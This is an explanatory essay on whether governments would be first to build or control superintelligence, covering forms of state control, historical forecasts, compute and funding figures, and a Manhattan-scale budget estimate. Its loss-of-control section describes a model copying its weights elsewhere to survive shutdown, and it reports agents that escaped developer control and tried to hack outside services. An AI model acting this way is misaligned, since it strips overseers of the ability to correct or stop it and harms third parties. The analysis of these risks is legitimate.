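# Governments as First Developers of Superintelligence, and the Risks of State-Controlled AI

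## What would count as a government building superintelligence?

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every intellectual field. Nobody has built it yet, but several private firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are working towards it. The governments of the United States and China treat the most advanced AI as a matter of national security. A state can make law, imprison people and wage war, so a superintelligent system under its control would raise dangers that a company's product would not. Whether a state is likely to build superintelligence first depends partly on what counts as building it. Officials could train the system themselves, direct a company to do it, or take control of one that a company had already finished.

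### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as skilled people. One such system could draft a contract, repair a payroll program and plan a chemistry experiment, each to a professional standard. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a lower bar in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study. They place AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and they expect the first AGI to exceed humans on many of them because AI abilities are so uneven. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that GPT-4, a 2023 model, scored 27% on a test across ten cognitive domains, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Models of that period did well at mathematics and poorly at storing long-term memories. Both GPT models are now well behind the most capable models.

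*AI as IA* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's older definition of superintelligence as a mind that far outperforms people at thinking "in virtually all domains of interest". Genewein and colleagues offer a more concrete test. In almost any field, a superintelligent system would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it would do so in a tenth of the time or less. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human, fails this test because it does only one thing. AI's recent mathematical results, such as the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers, do not meet it either.

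Governments sometimes use the word more loosely. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) applies the label "Super Intelligence (SI)" to twelve American research projects worth $159 million, on subjects such as enzyme design and geothermal reservoirs. These projects apply AI to science, and none attempts to build superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

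Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI. A training run might occupy a large data centre for months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the compute, data and specialist labour behind a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. When a company publishes an "open-weight" model, anyone can download it and the company cannot recall it. Users can also remove its safeguards more easily than those of a model they can only use through a company's website.

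An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that occurs when AI systems do the research that improves AI. Suppose a model finds a way to train its successor with half the compute. The same data centre can then train a better researcher, which may find the next saving sooner. Under exponential growth, each doubling of capability takes the same time, say a year. Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first takes a year, the second six months and the third three, and the pattern continues, infinitely many doublings would take only two years in total. Genewein and colleagues treat hyperbolic growth as a serious possibility, but they note that in finite systems frictions usually slow such growth long before it reaches infinity. Nobody knows where those frictions would begin for automated AI research.

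A project that went through such an explosion alone might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The United States did not have one even when it alone had the atomic bomb, from 1945 to 1949. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that a project might have such an advantage if it could disarm every other military without bloodshed or stop all competitors from finishing their own systems. Forethought calls these examples speculative, and they are based on the assumption that the explosion is fast, lasts a long time and stays inside one project.

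Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system that pursues aims they did not intend. For example, a model might copy its weights to servers unknown to its developer and keep running after the developer tried to shut it down. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions: the system must have the abilities to undermine human control, it must tend to use them that way, and people must have deployed it where it has the chance. Their review, which covers evidence up to December 2025, concluded that the systems of the time lacked the abilities. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), from October, still found only "weak plausibility" for such scenarios but recommended continued monitoring. By August 2026, according to InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026), agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped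 their developers' control and tried to hack outside services. These were lesser failures, because full loss of control requires that regaining control be extremely difficult or impossible.

### Degrees of state control

Nationalisation, the usual word for a government takeover of an industry, means transferring a company's ownership to the state. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the term obscures the real issues, which are custody of the models, authority over their release, access to them and the final say over their use. Three questions cover most of these issues: who decides what to train, who holds the weights, and who gives the system its instructions? The table gives typical answers, from the lightest state involvement to the heaviest.

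| Form of state control | Who decides what to train | Who holds the weights | Who gives instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regulation | The company, within the law | The company | The company and its customers |
| Testing before release | The company | The company; state testers get temporary access | The company and its customers, once testing ends |
| Defence contract | The company, sometimes to a military specification | The company, often with a copy on classified systems | The military, for its own copy and within the contract |
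| Part-ownership | Company managers, with the state as one shareholder | The company | The company and its customers |
| Consortium run for the state | A board that answers to the government | The consortium, at sites the state secures | The government, through the board |
| Full nationalisation | The government | The government | The government |
| Secret military programme | A military or intelligence agency | The same agency | A small group of cleared officials |

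Regulation and testing leave the company in charge of development. A US executive order of June 2026, for example, created a voluntary process for companies to give federal evaluators access to a model for 30 days before release, and it rejected any licensing requirement. Even if a government could block a release, the company would still choose its next training run and could keep using the unreleased model internally.

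Under a defence contract, the military gives daily orders to its own copy of the model, while the company still decides what to train and uses the contract to limit what the military may do with the model. Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over those limits in early 2026, because Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

Part-ownership of an AI company can be a smaller step towards a government building superintelligence than a defence contract, though it sounds like a bigger one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly floated the idea that leading AI companies should each give US sovereign funds 5% of their equity, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. An ordinary 5% shareholder collects any dividends and votes at meetings, but cannot order a training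 run, take a copy of the weights or tell the model what to do. A shareholder with a controlling stake has more power because it can replace the board.

With a consortium, the government starts to make the main decisions, so the effort is best called a state project, whoever formally owns the assets. Companies might pool their chips and researchers under a public board while keeping their shares and names. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists this kind of public-private partnership among Washington's options, along with nationalising the developers or starting an independent government project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a partnership between the United States and its allies would be better than a purely national project, which other countries would see as a threat to their security. A partnership in which the government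 only contributed money and let the companies run the project would belong higher up the table, despite its name.

The standard precedent for a secret military programme is the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort that produced the atomic bomb. The government directed that work from the start, and as *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out, no private actor has ever had authority to develop nuclear weapons. Secrecy adds to the control that ownership gives a government, because legislators and courts that could argue over a nationalised company may not know that a classified programme exists.

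### Why ownership is a poor guide

Each of the three questions concerns a different power. Whoever directs training decides what the system can do and whose wishes it follows. Forethought notes that someone has to choose the written principles that developers align an AGI to, and rule on cases those principles leave unclear. By default, whoever governs the project does this. Whoever holds the weights can copy the model, retrain it or switch it off. Whoever gives the model instructions determines what it does on a given day.

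Under American law, the government could gain these powers without taking ownership of the companies. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and facilities and require companies to accept contracts for national defence. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, observes that on a literal reading the government could use the Act to monopolise the compute needed for frontier training. Companies would still belong to their shareholders, but none could train a leading model outside the government's project. People disagree about whether courts and Congress would allow this.

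Soft nationalisation means that a government increases its control over private firms through law, contracts and pressure, without taking ownership. China's government needs formal takeovers less than Washington does because it already has many ways to steer private firms. It can make a private lab serve as a national asset, in the Cairo Review's phrase, "without changing the nameplate on the door".

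Conversely, a state could buy an AI company outright and let the existing managers run it as a business, as governments have often done with airlines and banks. The state would then receive the profits and bear the losses, but little else would change until ministers used their power over the board.

The three questions do not always have clear answers. Some AI companies run their models in a cloud provider's data centres, so one firm may own the weights while another owns the machines that store them, and a government might put pressure on either. More than one party can also give a model instructions. A company can train a model to refuse certain orders, and a general who uses it then works within limits the company set. To remove those limits, the military would need either the company's cooperation or the weights and people who knew how to retrain the model.

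### Building first and controlling first

The first developer of superintelligence is the body that directs its training. The first controller, which may be a different body, is the first one able to direct the finished system and keep others from doing so.

Suppose a company finishes training a superintelligent model in March and federal officials take over its data centres in April. The company developed the system but controlled it only for as long as the government let it. Forethought expects something like this if a private firm develops superintelligence first. A government starts with far more physical force than any company under its jurisdiction, can monitor the company, and can intervene, or threaten to, once it sees how powerful the company is becoming. The result would be a hastily assembled government-led project. But officials would have to notice in time, and in a very fast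 intelligence explosion, a few weeks might be enough for the company to become too powerful for the government to control.

A foreign intelligence service could also gain control of a superintelligent system by stealing a copy of its weights, without having trained anything, although the original developer would still have its own copy. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by RAND, the American policy research organisation, that AI companies may be unable to protect their weights from well-resourced states without government help. A government could also build the system itself and then lose control of it, in which case it would be the first developer but no one would control the system.

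A government could therefore control the first superintelligence without having built it. Evidence that companies are ahead in developing AI counts heavily against a forecast that a government will build it, but much less against a forecast that a government will control it. How a government gains control also matters, because a state that took charge late would inherit a system trained to someone else's principles, with any flaws left by that training.

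### Who leads in December 2026

Private American companies hold the strongest AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead among publicly available systems, and the leading companies have stronger models that they have not released. Companies now normally delay selling the models they build. Anthropic, for example, at first gave its Mythos model only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software, because of its skill at cyberattacks. Public products therefore don't fully show what the most advanced models can do. The best open-weight models come from Chinese developers and follow some months behind. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders similarly wrote that Chinese open models may trail the leading American laboratories by only a few months, according to InternetUA.

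No government is publicly known to have trained a model at the frontier. Governments appear mainly as customers, funders and testers. The Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's programme to speed up science with AI, relies heavily on private suppliers. Eleven partners have committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits to its consortium, including $1 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Energy Department is deploying AI agents across its national laboratories. A government with its own frontier model would presumably rely less on private suppliers, but that is indirect evidence, and a classified programme would be kept secret.

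As far as is publicly known, companies in both countries still decide what to train. State involvement is most advanced on the third question, because American military and intelligence agencies already give instructions to company-built models inside classified systems.

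## Why have people expected governments to get there first?

Private companies lead AI development as of December 2026, but several people who wrote about superintelligence before the current boom expected a government to end up controlling it. Most of them reasoned by analogy with nuclear weapons, arguing that officials would not leave a technology in private hands once they understood that it could decide wars.

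### The texts behind the forecast

Early discussion was about regulation. Some authors wanted laws to slow AI down, while others replied that competition between countries would defeat such laws, sometimes citing the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Carl Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, examined how software as capable as a skilled person differs from nuclear weapons. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) imagined an "AI Manhattan Project", in which a government would try to get advanced AI months, or even years, before its rivals. States that distrusted their rivals, or wanted such power for themselves, would have strong reasons to bring any system capable of an intelligence explosion under government control.

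In a footnote to *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) described a discussion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, about whether the American government might try to prevent human-level AI because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, since prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. This was one conversation, and it was about whether the government would block AI, not whether it would take it over.

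Given these incentives, Brian Tomasik wrote in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013) that there was a "decent chance" governments would build AGI first. He thought the US military would at some point confiscate the work from Google or Facebook, if it was not already secretly ahead of them. He concluded more cautiously that governments would probably end up controlling AI development, or at least working closely with Google. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom similarly expected governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to an intelligence explosion. He thought a powerful state might also try to acquire a foreign project through theft, bribery, kidnapping or conquest, or else destroy it.

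In a 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Sam Altman proposed that companies periodically show regulators what their systems can do. He added in brackets that governments, once serious about superhuman AI, were "likely to out-resource any private company". Tomasik later cited this as agreement that governments would probably dominate AI development in the long run. Altman's claim was weaker, because it depended on governments becoming serious, and he also thought American companies would probably be involved in some way.

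The most detailed version is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Project* (2024), part of an essay series called *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He argued that a state chain of command would be preferable to a chief executive's, but he presented the forecast as a description of what would happen whether people liked it or not. He suggested that AI companies, cloud providers and the government might form a joint venture, working together much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin works with the Pentagon. He did not expect literal nationalisation. He predicted that as results accumulated, scientists, executives and officials would agree that superintelligence was near, and the government would then move suddenly. He compared this to March 2020, when weeks of inaction over Covid gave way to a national shutdown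 and emergency spending worth more than 10% of GDP.

### The argument in four premises

None of these writers sets the reasoning out formally, but it comes to this:

1. Superintelligence would have decisive military value.
2. Governments will notice this in time to act.
3. A government can seize private projects on its territory, or outspend them.
4. No special circumstance will let a private project escape.

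If all four are true, a government will be the first to control superintelligence, but it will be the first to build it only if it outspends the companies or takes over their projects before they finish. Bostrom makes the same distinction for the atomic bomb. Scientists and engineers built it, but the military controlled them, and the military took direction from a government that answered to American voters.

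The argument requires all four premises to be true, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all four being true would be about 41%. In practice the premises are linked. For example, a slow approach to superintelligence would give officials more time to notice it and leave companies fewer ways to escape government control.

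### Military value

Shulman and Armstrong contrast an intelligence explosion with progress in drones. A country slightly behind in drones can still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. An intelligence explosion would speed up development of new capabilities in general, so a rival a few months behind might be many generations of technology behind.

Bostrom gives an example in which an AI takes a year to go from human level to strong superintelligence. After nine months, it contributes more to its own improvement than all the people working on it, and the rest takes three months. A project with a six-month lead finishes in month 12. Its rival, which started in month 6, will not reach the nine-month turning point until month 15, so the leader has three months to disable the rival.

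In a guest passage in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that new technologies usually spread through the world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition, before a small group can exploit them alone. A team with a budget of $1 billion would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a team with $100 billion would need a hundredfold rise. His objection weakens the forecast less than it might seem to, since he also thought, as he wrote in the comments, that a firm that became economically dominant was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with taking the world's resources.

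Military analysts are also divided on how closely superintelligence would resemble the bomb. The Modern War Institute at West Point finds the comparison compelling if superintelligence could override cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems, but warns that the comparison may exaggerate how soon the effects would appear. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, considers whether AGI would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly make destructive capabilities more widely available. The forecast that governments will get there first does not depend on the answer, because a government could take over a project if its officials believed superintelligence would be decisive, even if they were mistaken.

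### Whether governments would notice

Bostrom was far from confident on this point, and concluded that nobody could rule out a total intelligence failure. In 2014 intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking hard for promising AI projects, and he expected them to start only when prestigious scientists believed that superintelligence might be near. Even then, a breakthrough might come without warning. The subject might become taboo through religious or political controversy, or through association with hype. Companies might lobby to protect a profitable business, and political leaders might ignore good intelligence.

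Some of this is now out of date. Governments already treat advanced AI as a matter of national security, and the leading projects are easier to monitor than Bostrom supposed. He wrote that AI research needed only a personal computer, but training a leading model now takes a large data centre. A government that wants to track only the leading projects needs to watch just a handful of companies.

Officials could still miss the moment when a system inside one company begins to improve quickly. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), an investigation by the firm Gladstone AI, quotes a former researcher who said that the government "doesn't really know what's going on in the labs". American agencies face constitutional limits on spying on American companies and Chinese agencies do not, so the Chinese government may at times know more about OpenAI's newest work than the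 American government does. The voluntary testing process of June 2026 does little about models that a company keeps for its own use.

### Seizing or outspending

The US government can raise more money than any company. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and Congress approved Covid spending on that scale within weeks. Altman's condition still applies, though, and so far private investors have paid for most of the expansion.

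Even with enough money, a government would need time to build data centres. Harris and Harris note that lead times for essential infrastructure are measured in years. A government that started late would therefore save time by taking over the companies' facilities, so seizure or forced partnership is likelier than a rival project built from nothing. The companies' expertise is another reason to expect this route. Tomasik conceded that the US government as a whole is slow and incompetent with computers, and he rested his case on two exceptions, the National Security Agency and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Neither is publicly known to have trained a frontier model. Tomasik hardly discusses how far law and politics would allow a seizure.

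### Tomasik's three exceptions

Tomasik named three ways private research might avoid nationalisation. One, which remains the most serious exception, is a leap in capability so sudden that it is over before anyone realises what is coming. Bostrom considered intelligence explosions lasting hours, days or weeks, and few governments could learn of one, decide on a response and carry it out in that time.

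The developers might also stay hidden. Tomasik thought this would become harder as surveillance improved, and the size of modern data centres has made it harder still. Bostrom worried that an ordinary software business could serve as a front, but such a business would now use enough electricity to raise suspicion. A well-known company can still conceal what its unreleased models can do, so partial secrecy is more plausible than a hidden laboratory.

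The last exception is a safe haven, a country where no government could take over the developers. Tomasik expected other countries to prevent this, much as they act against terrorism abroad. The host government would also have the same motives as any other, so a company that fled the United States might still be seized by its new host.

### Foreign spies

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone might make a government project necessary. He doubts that a private company could protect the weights of a superintelligent model from an all-out effort by Chinese intelligence to steal them. Protecting them would require extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, work in rooms built for classified material, and physical defence of the data centres. He also thinks that discovering Chinese infiltration could finally provoke the government to act.

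Gladstone AI's investigation supports this argument. Over 12 months, Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, former special forces operators and researchers at the leading AI companies. They conclude that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American lab. During an earlier investigation, from 2022 to early 2024, insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that their employer was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on everything it did. Some interviewees consider it very possible that an American company will get close to superintelligence, Chinese spies will copy what they need and sabotage the company's further work, and Chinese firms will finish the system.

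Outsiders cannot easily check this evidence, because much of it comes from anonymous interviews and parts of the published version are blacked out. Harris and Harris also cite public cases, such as a former Google engineer who passed trade secrets to Chinese firms and hackers who obtained a cryptographic key from Microsoft. Both cases show serious espionage, but neither involved the weights of a frontier model. Harris and Harris also say that most of the labs have since improved their security, though not by enough.

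Even if the companies are as exposed to espionage as Harris and Harris believe, the government could guard their data centres and vet their staff without deciding which models the companies train. State control would not guarantee secrecy either. As Shulman and Armstrong point out, the Soviet Union infiltrated the Manhattan Project and used what it learned to build the bomb it tested in 1949. Harris and Harris warn that a national project built with today's supply chain could contain Chinese-made components equipped for surveillance or sabotage. The threat of espionage is therefore a better reason to expect closer government involvement than to expect the government to take charge.

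### The precedents

Tomasik cites the Manhattan Project, the Space Race and ARPANET as evidence that the US government makes technical breakthroughs "when it really tries". The Manhattan Project is the closest parallel in motive. A few scientists saw the military use of a discovery before officials did, and the government eventually gathered a large share of the world's best physicists and produced a bomb within four years. But no company was close to building an atomic bomb in 1939, and no private customer wanted one. Nuclear weapons also need rare radioactive materials and large, easily identified equipment, whereas AI needs skilled researchers and computing hardware, which companies already have.

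The programme also started slowly. The physicist Leo Szilard drafted a warning letter, which Albert Einstein signed and sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. Roosevelt's government set up an advisory committee on uranium, but little happened. According to Aschenbrenner, Enrico Fermi waited months for a research grant of $6,000, about $135,000 in today's money, and Szilard believed that official delays set the project back by at least a year. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable. The American committee ignored the British report for months, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Bostrom adds that Roosevelt remained sceptical even after the project had reached full size.

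Aschenbrenner takes this as a sign that the government will step in, but late. The comparison is less reassuring than he suggests, because no private firm could have finished a bomb while officials hesitated. A two-year delay today would last twice as long as the whole transition to superintelligence in Bostrom's example.

The American Apollo programme, which landed people on the Moon in 1969, showed that a government can pay for and direct an enormous engineering effort for the sake of prestige. Private contractors built much of the hardware, which fits Aschenbrenner's idea of a joint venture. But NASA did not have to overtake an industry already ahead of it, and there was no market for Moon landings. Leads in the wider Space Race were also short. Bostrom's table of technology races between the superpowers puts the gap at about four months for satellites and one month for human spaceflight,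 compared with 49 months for the atomic bomb. All six technologies in the table are weapons or launch systems developed for states, so they are a poor guide to AI, a product that millions of people already use.

ARPANET, the Pentagon-funded network that preceded the internet, is technologically more similar to AI, but its history counts against the forecast. Although the government paid for the early research, it did not keep control, and private companies later built most of the commercial internet.

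A better precedent for a secret government lead comes from cryptography. Academics published two of the central ideas of public-key cryptography in 1976 and 1978. According to Bostrom, it later emerged that cryptographers in Britain's communications security group had known both since the early 1970s. That work needed little more than mathematicians, whereas a secret frontier AI project would have to hide its chips and power supply.

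Military aircraft may be the best match. Boeing built the B-29 bomber for the US government during the Second World War, in a programme that cost more than the Manhattan Project. It later used technology from its jet bombers in the 707 airliner. The state controlled the weapons, and Boeing kept a civilian business. Aschenbrenner admits this arrangement would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, since companies make parts for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a complete one.

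### Aschenbrenner's predictions in December 2026

Aschenbrenner attached dates to many of his claims. The table lists the main ones and an undated claim about open models that has already failed.

| Prediction | His date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats people with PhDs at raw problem-solving | 2025–26 | True |
| AI earns big technology companies over $100 billion a year | 2025–26 | True as an annualised rate |
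| Frightening demonstrations, such as autonomous hacking | Before the government project | True |
| Washington asks whether it needs an AGI Manhattan Project | 2026–27 | Partly true, and early |
| Openly released models trail the best by a couple of years | None | False; they trail by months |
| AI agents widely automate software engineering | 2027–28 | Not yet due |
| Companies train models on clusters costing over $100 billion | 2027–28 | Not yet due |
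| A government AGI project is under way | Late 2026 to 2028 | Not yet due; no public sign of one |
| An intelligence explosion is under way | 2028–29 | Not yet due |
| Superintelligence exists | 2030 | Not yet due |

The technical and commercial predictions have done well. AI has proved mathematical conjectures that specialists had failed to prove for years. *How did Leopold do?* (2026), a scorecard on the Effective Altruism Forum, used evidence up to March 2026 and put AI revenue at no more than $60 billion a year. Anthropic's model Claude did most of the analysis. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026).

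The political predictions have been less accurate. The scorecard rated the government's response as behind schedule, and it has not caught up since. Aschenbrenner expected frightening demonstrations of AI to push Washington towards a state project. Such demonstrations came, with AI agents trying to hack outside services, but Washington had settled on voluntary testing without licences. A congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI" in 2024, but Congress has not created one. Aschenbrenner had also asked rhetorically whether anyone would run the Manhattan Project in the United Arab Emirates. Dubach points out in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that the Trump administration authorised the export of 70,000 advanced AI chips to Emirati and Saudi firms in November 2025. A government that shared Aschenbrenner's view of AI would probably have kept those chips at home.

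His expectation of a formidable Chinese state effort is harder to judge. Harris and Harris cite about $250 billion in announced Chinese infrastructure investments, adjusted for purchasing power. A commenter on *How did Leopold do?* wrote that Chinese AI funding is tiny compared with America's, and that Beijing has held back its own companies by delaying imports of Nvidia chips.

*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* argues that the failed prediction about open models may weaken the case for a national project. If developers can cheaply reproduce frontier capability by training on another model's outputs, concentrated computing power gives less geopolitical advantage. This argument is persuasive if AI improves gradually. But in a rapid intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months might still be decisive, and the very best models remain private.

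Aschenbrenner's central prediction has until the end of 2028 to come true. He expected the leading companies to merge, more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are still competitors.

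## Why are companies ahead, and could they finish before a state steps in?

The US has not begun the government project that Aschenbrenner forecast in *Situational Awareness*. Private companies have bought most of the world's AI chips, and revenue from their customers helps them buy more. To develop superintelligence first, a state would have to catch up with these companies or take over a company's project before it finished.

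### Who has the chips

In 2019, governments and universities owned most AI computing power, including leading machines such as Summit, at an American national laboratory. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the private share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, public computing power grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, while private computing power grew by a factor of 2.7. At those rates, the ratio of private to public computing power would rise by half every year, from four to one in 2025 to six to one in 2026 and nine to one in 2027.

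A newer dataset from Epoch AI tracks who buys AI chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All other owners, including every government, university and Chinese company, shared the remaining 29%. The data do not cover all chips, so a secret government cluster could be missing, but it would have to be very large to change these shares much.

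The companies that train the best models do not own most of these chips. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly rent from cloud providers, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the two used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. The share is probably still less than half when xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta are included. A government could therefore get a lot of computing power quickly from the cloud providers without taking any from the AI companies, though other customers would have less.

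### Who has the money

Worldwide capital spending on AI chips and data centres will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or about 3% of American GDP, according to Epoch AI. The US National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic research across the sciences, has received roughly $9 billion a year in the mid-2020s. OpenAI alone expects to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times its 2025 total. At that rate, it would take OpenAI a little over a day to spend the $159 million that the Energy Department awarded to its twelve "Super Intelligence" projects.

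Companies can raise this money because AI sells. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Companies use the added revenue to buy more computing power, which helps them train better products.

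A state project would have no such income unless it also sold its models. A podcast Tom Reed recorded in June 2026 discusses a frontier project run by a group of democracies without the United States, which would cost about $500 billion over four years. The G7 countries other than the United States could afford that. But their finance ministries would have to borrow for a speculative venture with no business case, while risking American pressure and a backlash from their own voters. Reed's guest concluded that the project probably would not happen.

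Private funding also limits what Washington can do to the companies. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted in Willison (2026), points out that a company recovers much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. Investors have built data centres on the assumption that American AI companies can sell to the whole world. If the government restricted sales to a short list of approved customers, it would cut off the income that keeps American AI ahead, and would have to replace that money or accept slower progress.

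### Pay, purchasing and construction

U.S. federal law caps most ordinary civil-service salaries at just under $200,000 a year. Leading AI researchers can earn many times that, often in company shares. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian legislators, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that companies have so much more talent than governments partly because investors expect them to build superintelligence and make trillions of dollars. He thought closing the gap would take a long time. A government can get around its own pay scales by hiring contractors, as the Pentagon does for aircraft, but the experts then still work for a company.

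Purchasing rules add delay. In 2018 the Pentagon invited bids for JEDI, a cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It chose Microsoft in 2019, Amazon challenged the decision in court, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021. Within a similar period of about three years after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI was renting data centres that drew 1.9 gigawatts, about a third of New York City's average electricity use. But emergency powers can speed up purchasing, and governments have bought much faster in wartime.

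Governments have less power over construction times. Data centres that need more than a gigawatt usually take several years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. It puts the expansion of the Abilene site in Texas at about two years and Meta's Hyperion site at four to five. Upgrading a chip factory also takes about two years. A project that began with an empty field in 2027 might not have a leading data centre until 2029 or later.

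### What a Manhattan-scale budget could buy

A state could still use money and legal priority to produce a very large training run. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) describes a hypothetical project, started by the US government, that pools the private sector's chips and spends as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. The Manhattan Project's peak share was 0.4% of GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today, and Apollo-era NASA's was 0.8%, or about $244 billion.

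They measured the result in operations, the single additions and multiplications that a chip performs. Their first calculation uses the Apollo budget:

1. Three years at $244 billion a year comes to $732 billion. About 80% of it, or $586 billion, goes on hardware.
2. At 2025 prices, a dollar of hardware performs 22 billion operations a second. Chips become 30% better value each year, so three years of purchases together perform about 1.7×10²² operations a second.
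3. Using less precise arithmetic doubles that speed, but chips in a real training run reach only about 40% of their maximum. The usable speed is about 1.4×10²².
4. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, which gives about 1.2×10²⁹ operations.

By the same arithmetic, the Manhattan Project's budget would buy half as much, about 6×10²⁸ operations. Berg and Ho's second method projected Nvidia's sales and assumed that the government would gather most of America's AI chips into one project. The project would then have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, enough for a training run of about 3×10²⁹ operations. Their final estimate was a run of 2×10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about two years earlier than the existing trend would allow. That is 500 times the estimated size of the training run for xAI's Grok 3, the largest known in mid-2025, and about 10,000 times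 that for GPT-4.

Electricity would be less of an obstacle than it might seem. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but American companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. Berg and Ho thought the government could use the Defense Production Act to give the project priority.

The estimate assumes that the project has ample money and political support and that a war over Taiwan does not cut off the chip supply. It also leaves out the time researchers need for smaller experiments before a large training run. Berg and Ho admit that this need may have slowed OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They were not predicting that a project would happen.

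Their calculation also starts in 2025. A project that began in January 2027 and took as long would finish its training run around the middle of 2029. Private spending has grown to about four times the Apollo budget. A government at Apollo's rate would still spend nearly five times what OpenAI plans to spend on computing power in 2026, so Altman's old remark that a serious government could have more resources than any private company may still be right about OpenAI. But the government could not outspend the whole industry without a budget far beyond either precedent. It would gain more from pooling the computing power companies already own. Berg and Ho estimate that this alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring progress forward by about a year.

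### Control without a takeover

The government may get most of what it wants without a project of this kind. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, who study AI governance, argued in 2024 that Washington would gradually increase its control over the companies as national security concerns grew. They listed thirteen groups of measures, including monitoring a company's daily work, vetting its customers and restricting what its researchers may publish. Officials would combine these measures as needed and nationalise the companies outright only as a last resort.

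They think a full government takeover is unlikely for several reasons. AI had already attracted more than $1 trillion in private funding and employed tens of thousands of people, unlike nuclear research in 1940. American policy since the 1980s has favoured private competition. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth over $1 trillion, and their AI laboratories are so closely tied to their other products that the government could hardly remove a laboratory without damaging the rest of the company. Shareholders would fight a takeover in court and in Congress.

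Most of these obstacles would matter less to a government convinced that superintelligence would decide the country's survival. It could probably find the money and the legal authority, as governments do in wartime. Cheng and Katzke reply that the US government may care only about some kinds of control, such as keeping the best models from China. They also expect officials to take three to five years to become as worried as AI researchers are, and to try lighter measures in the meantime. This second argument is weaker than it was in 2024, because fast enough progress could produce superintelligence within that time.

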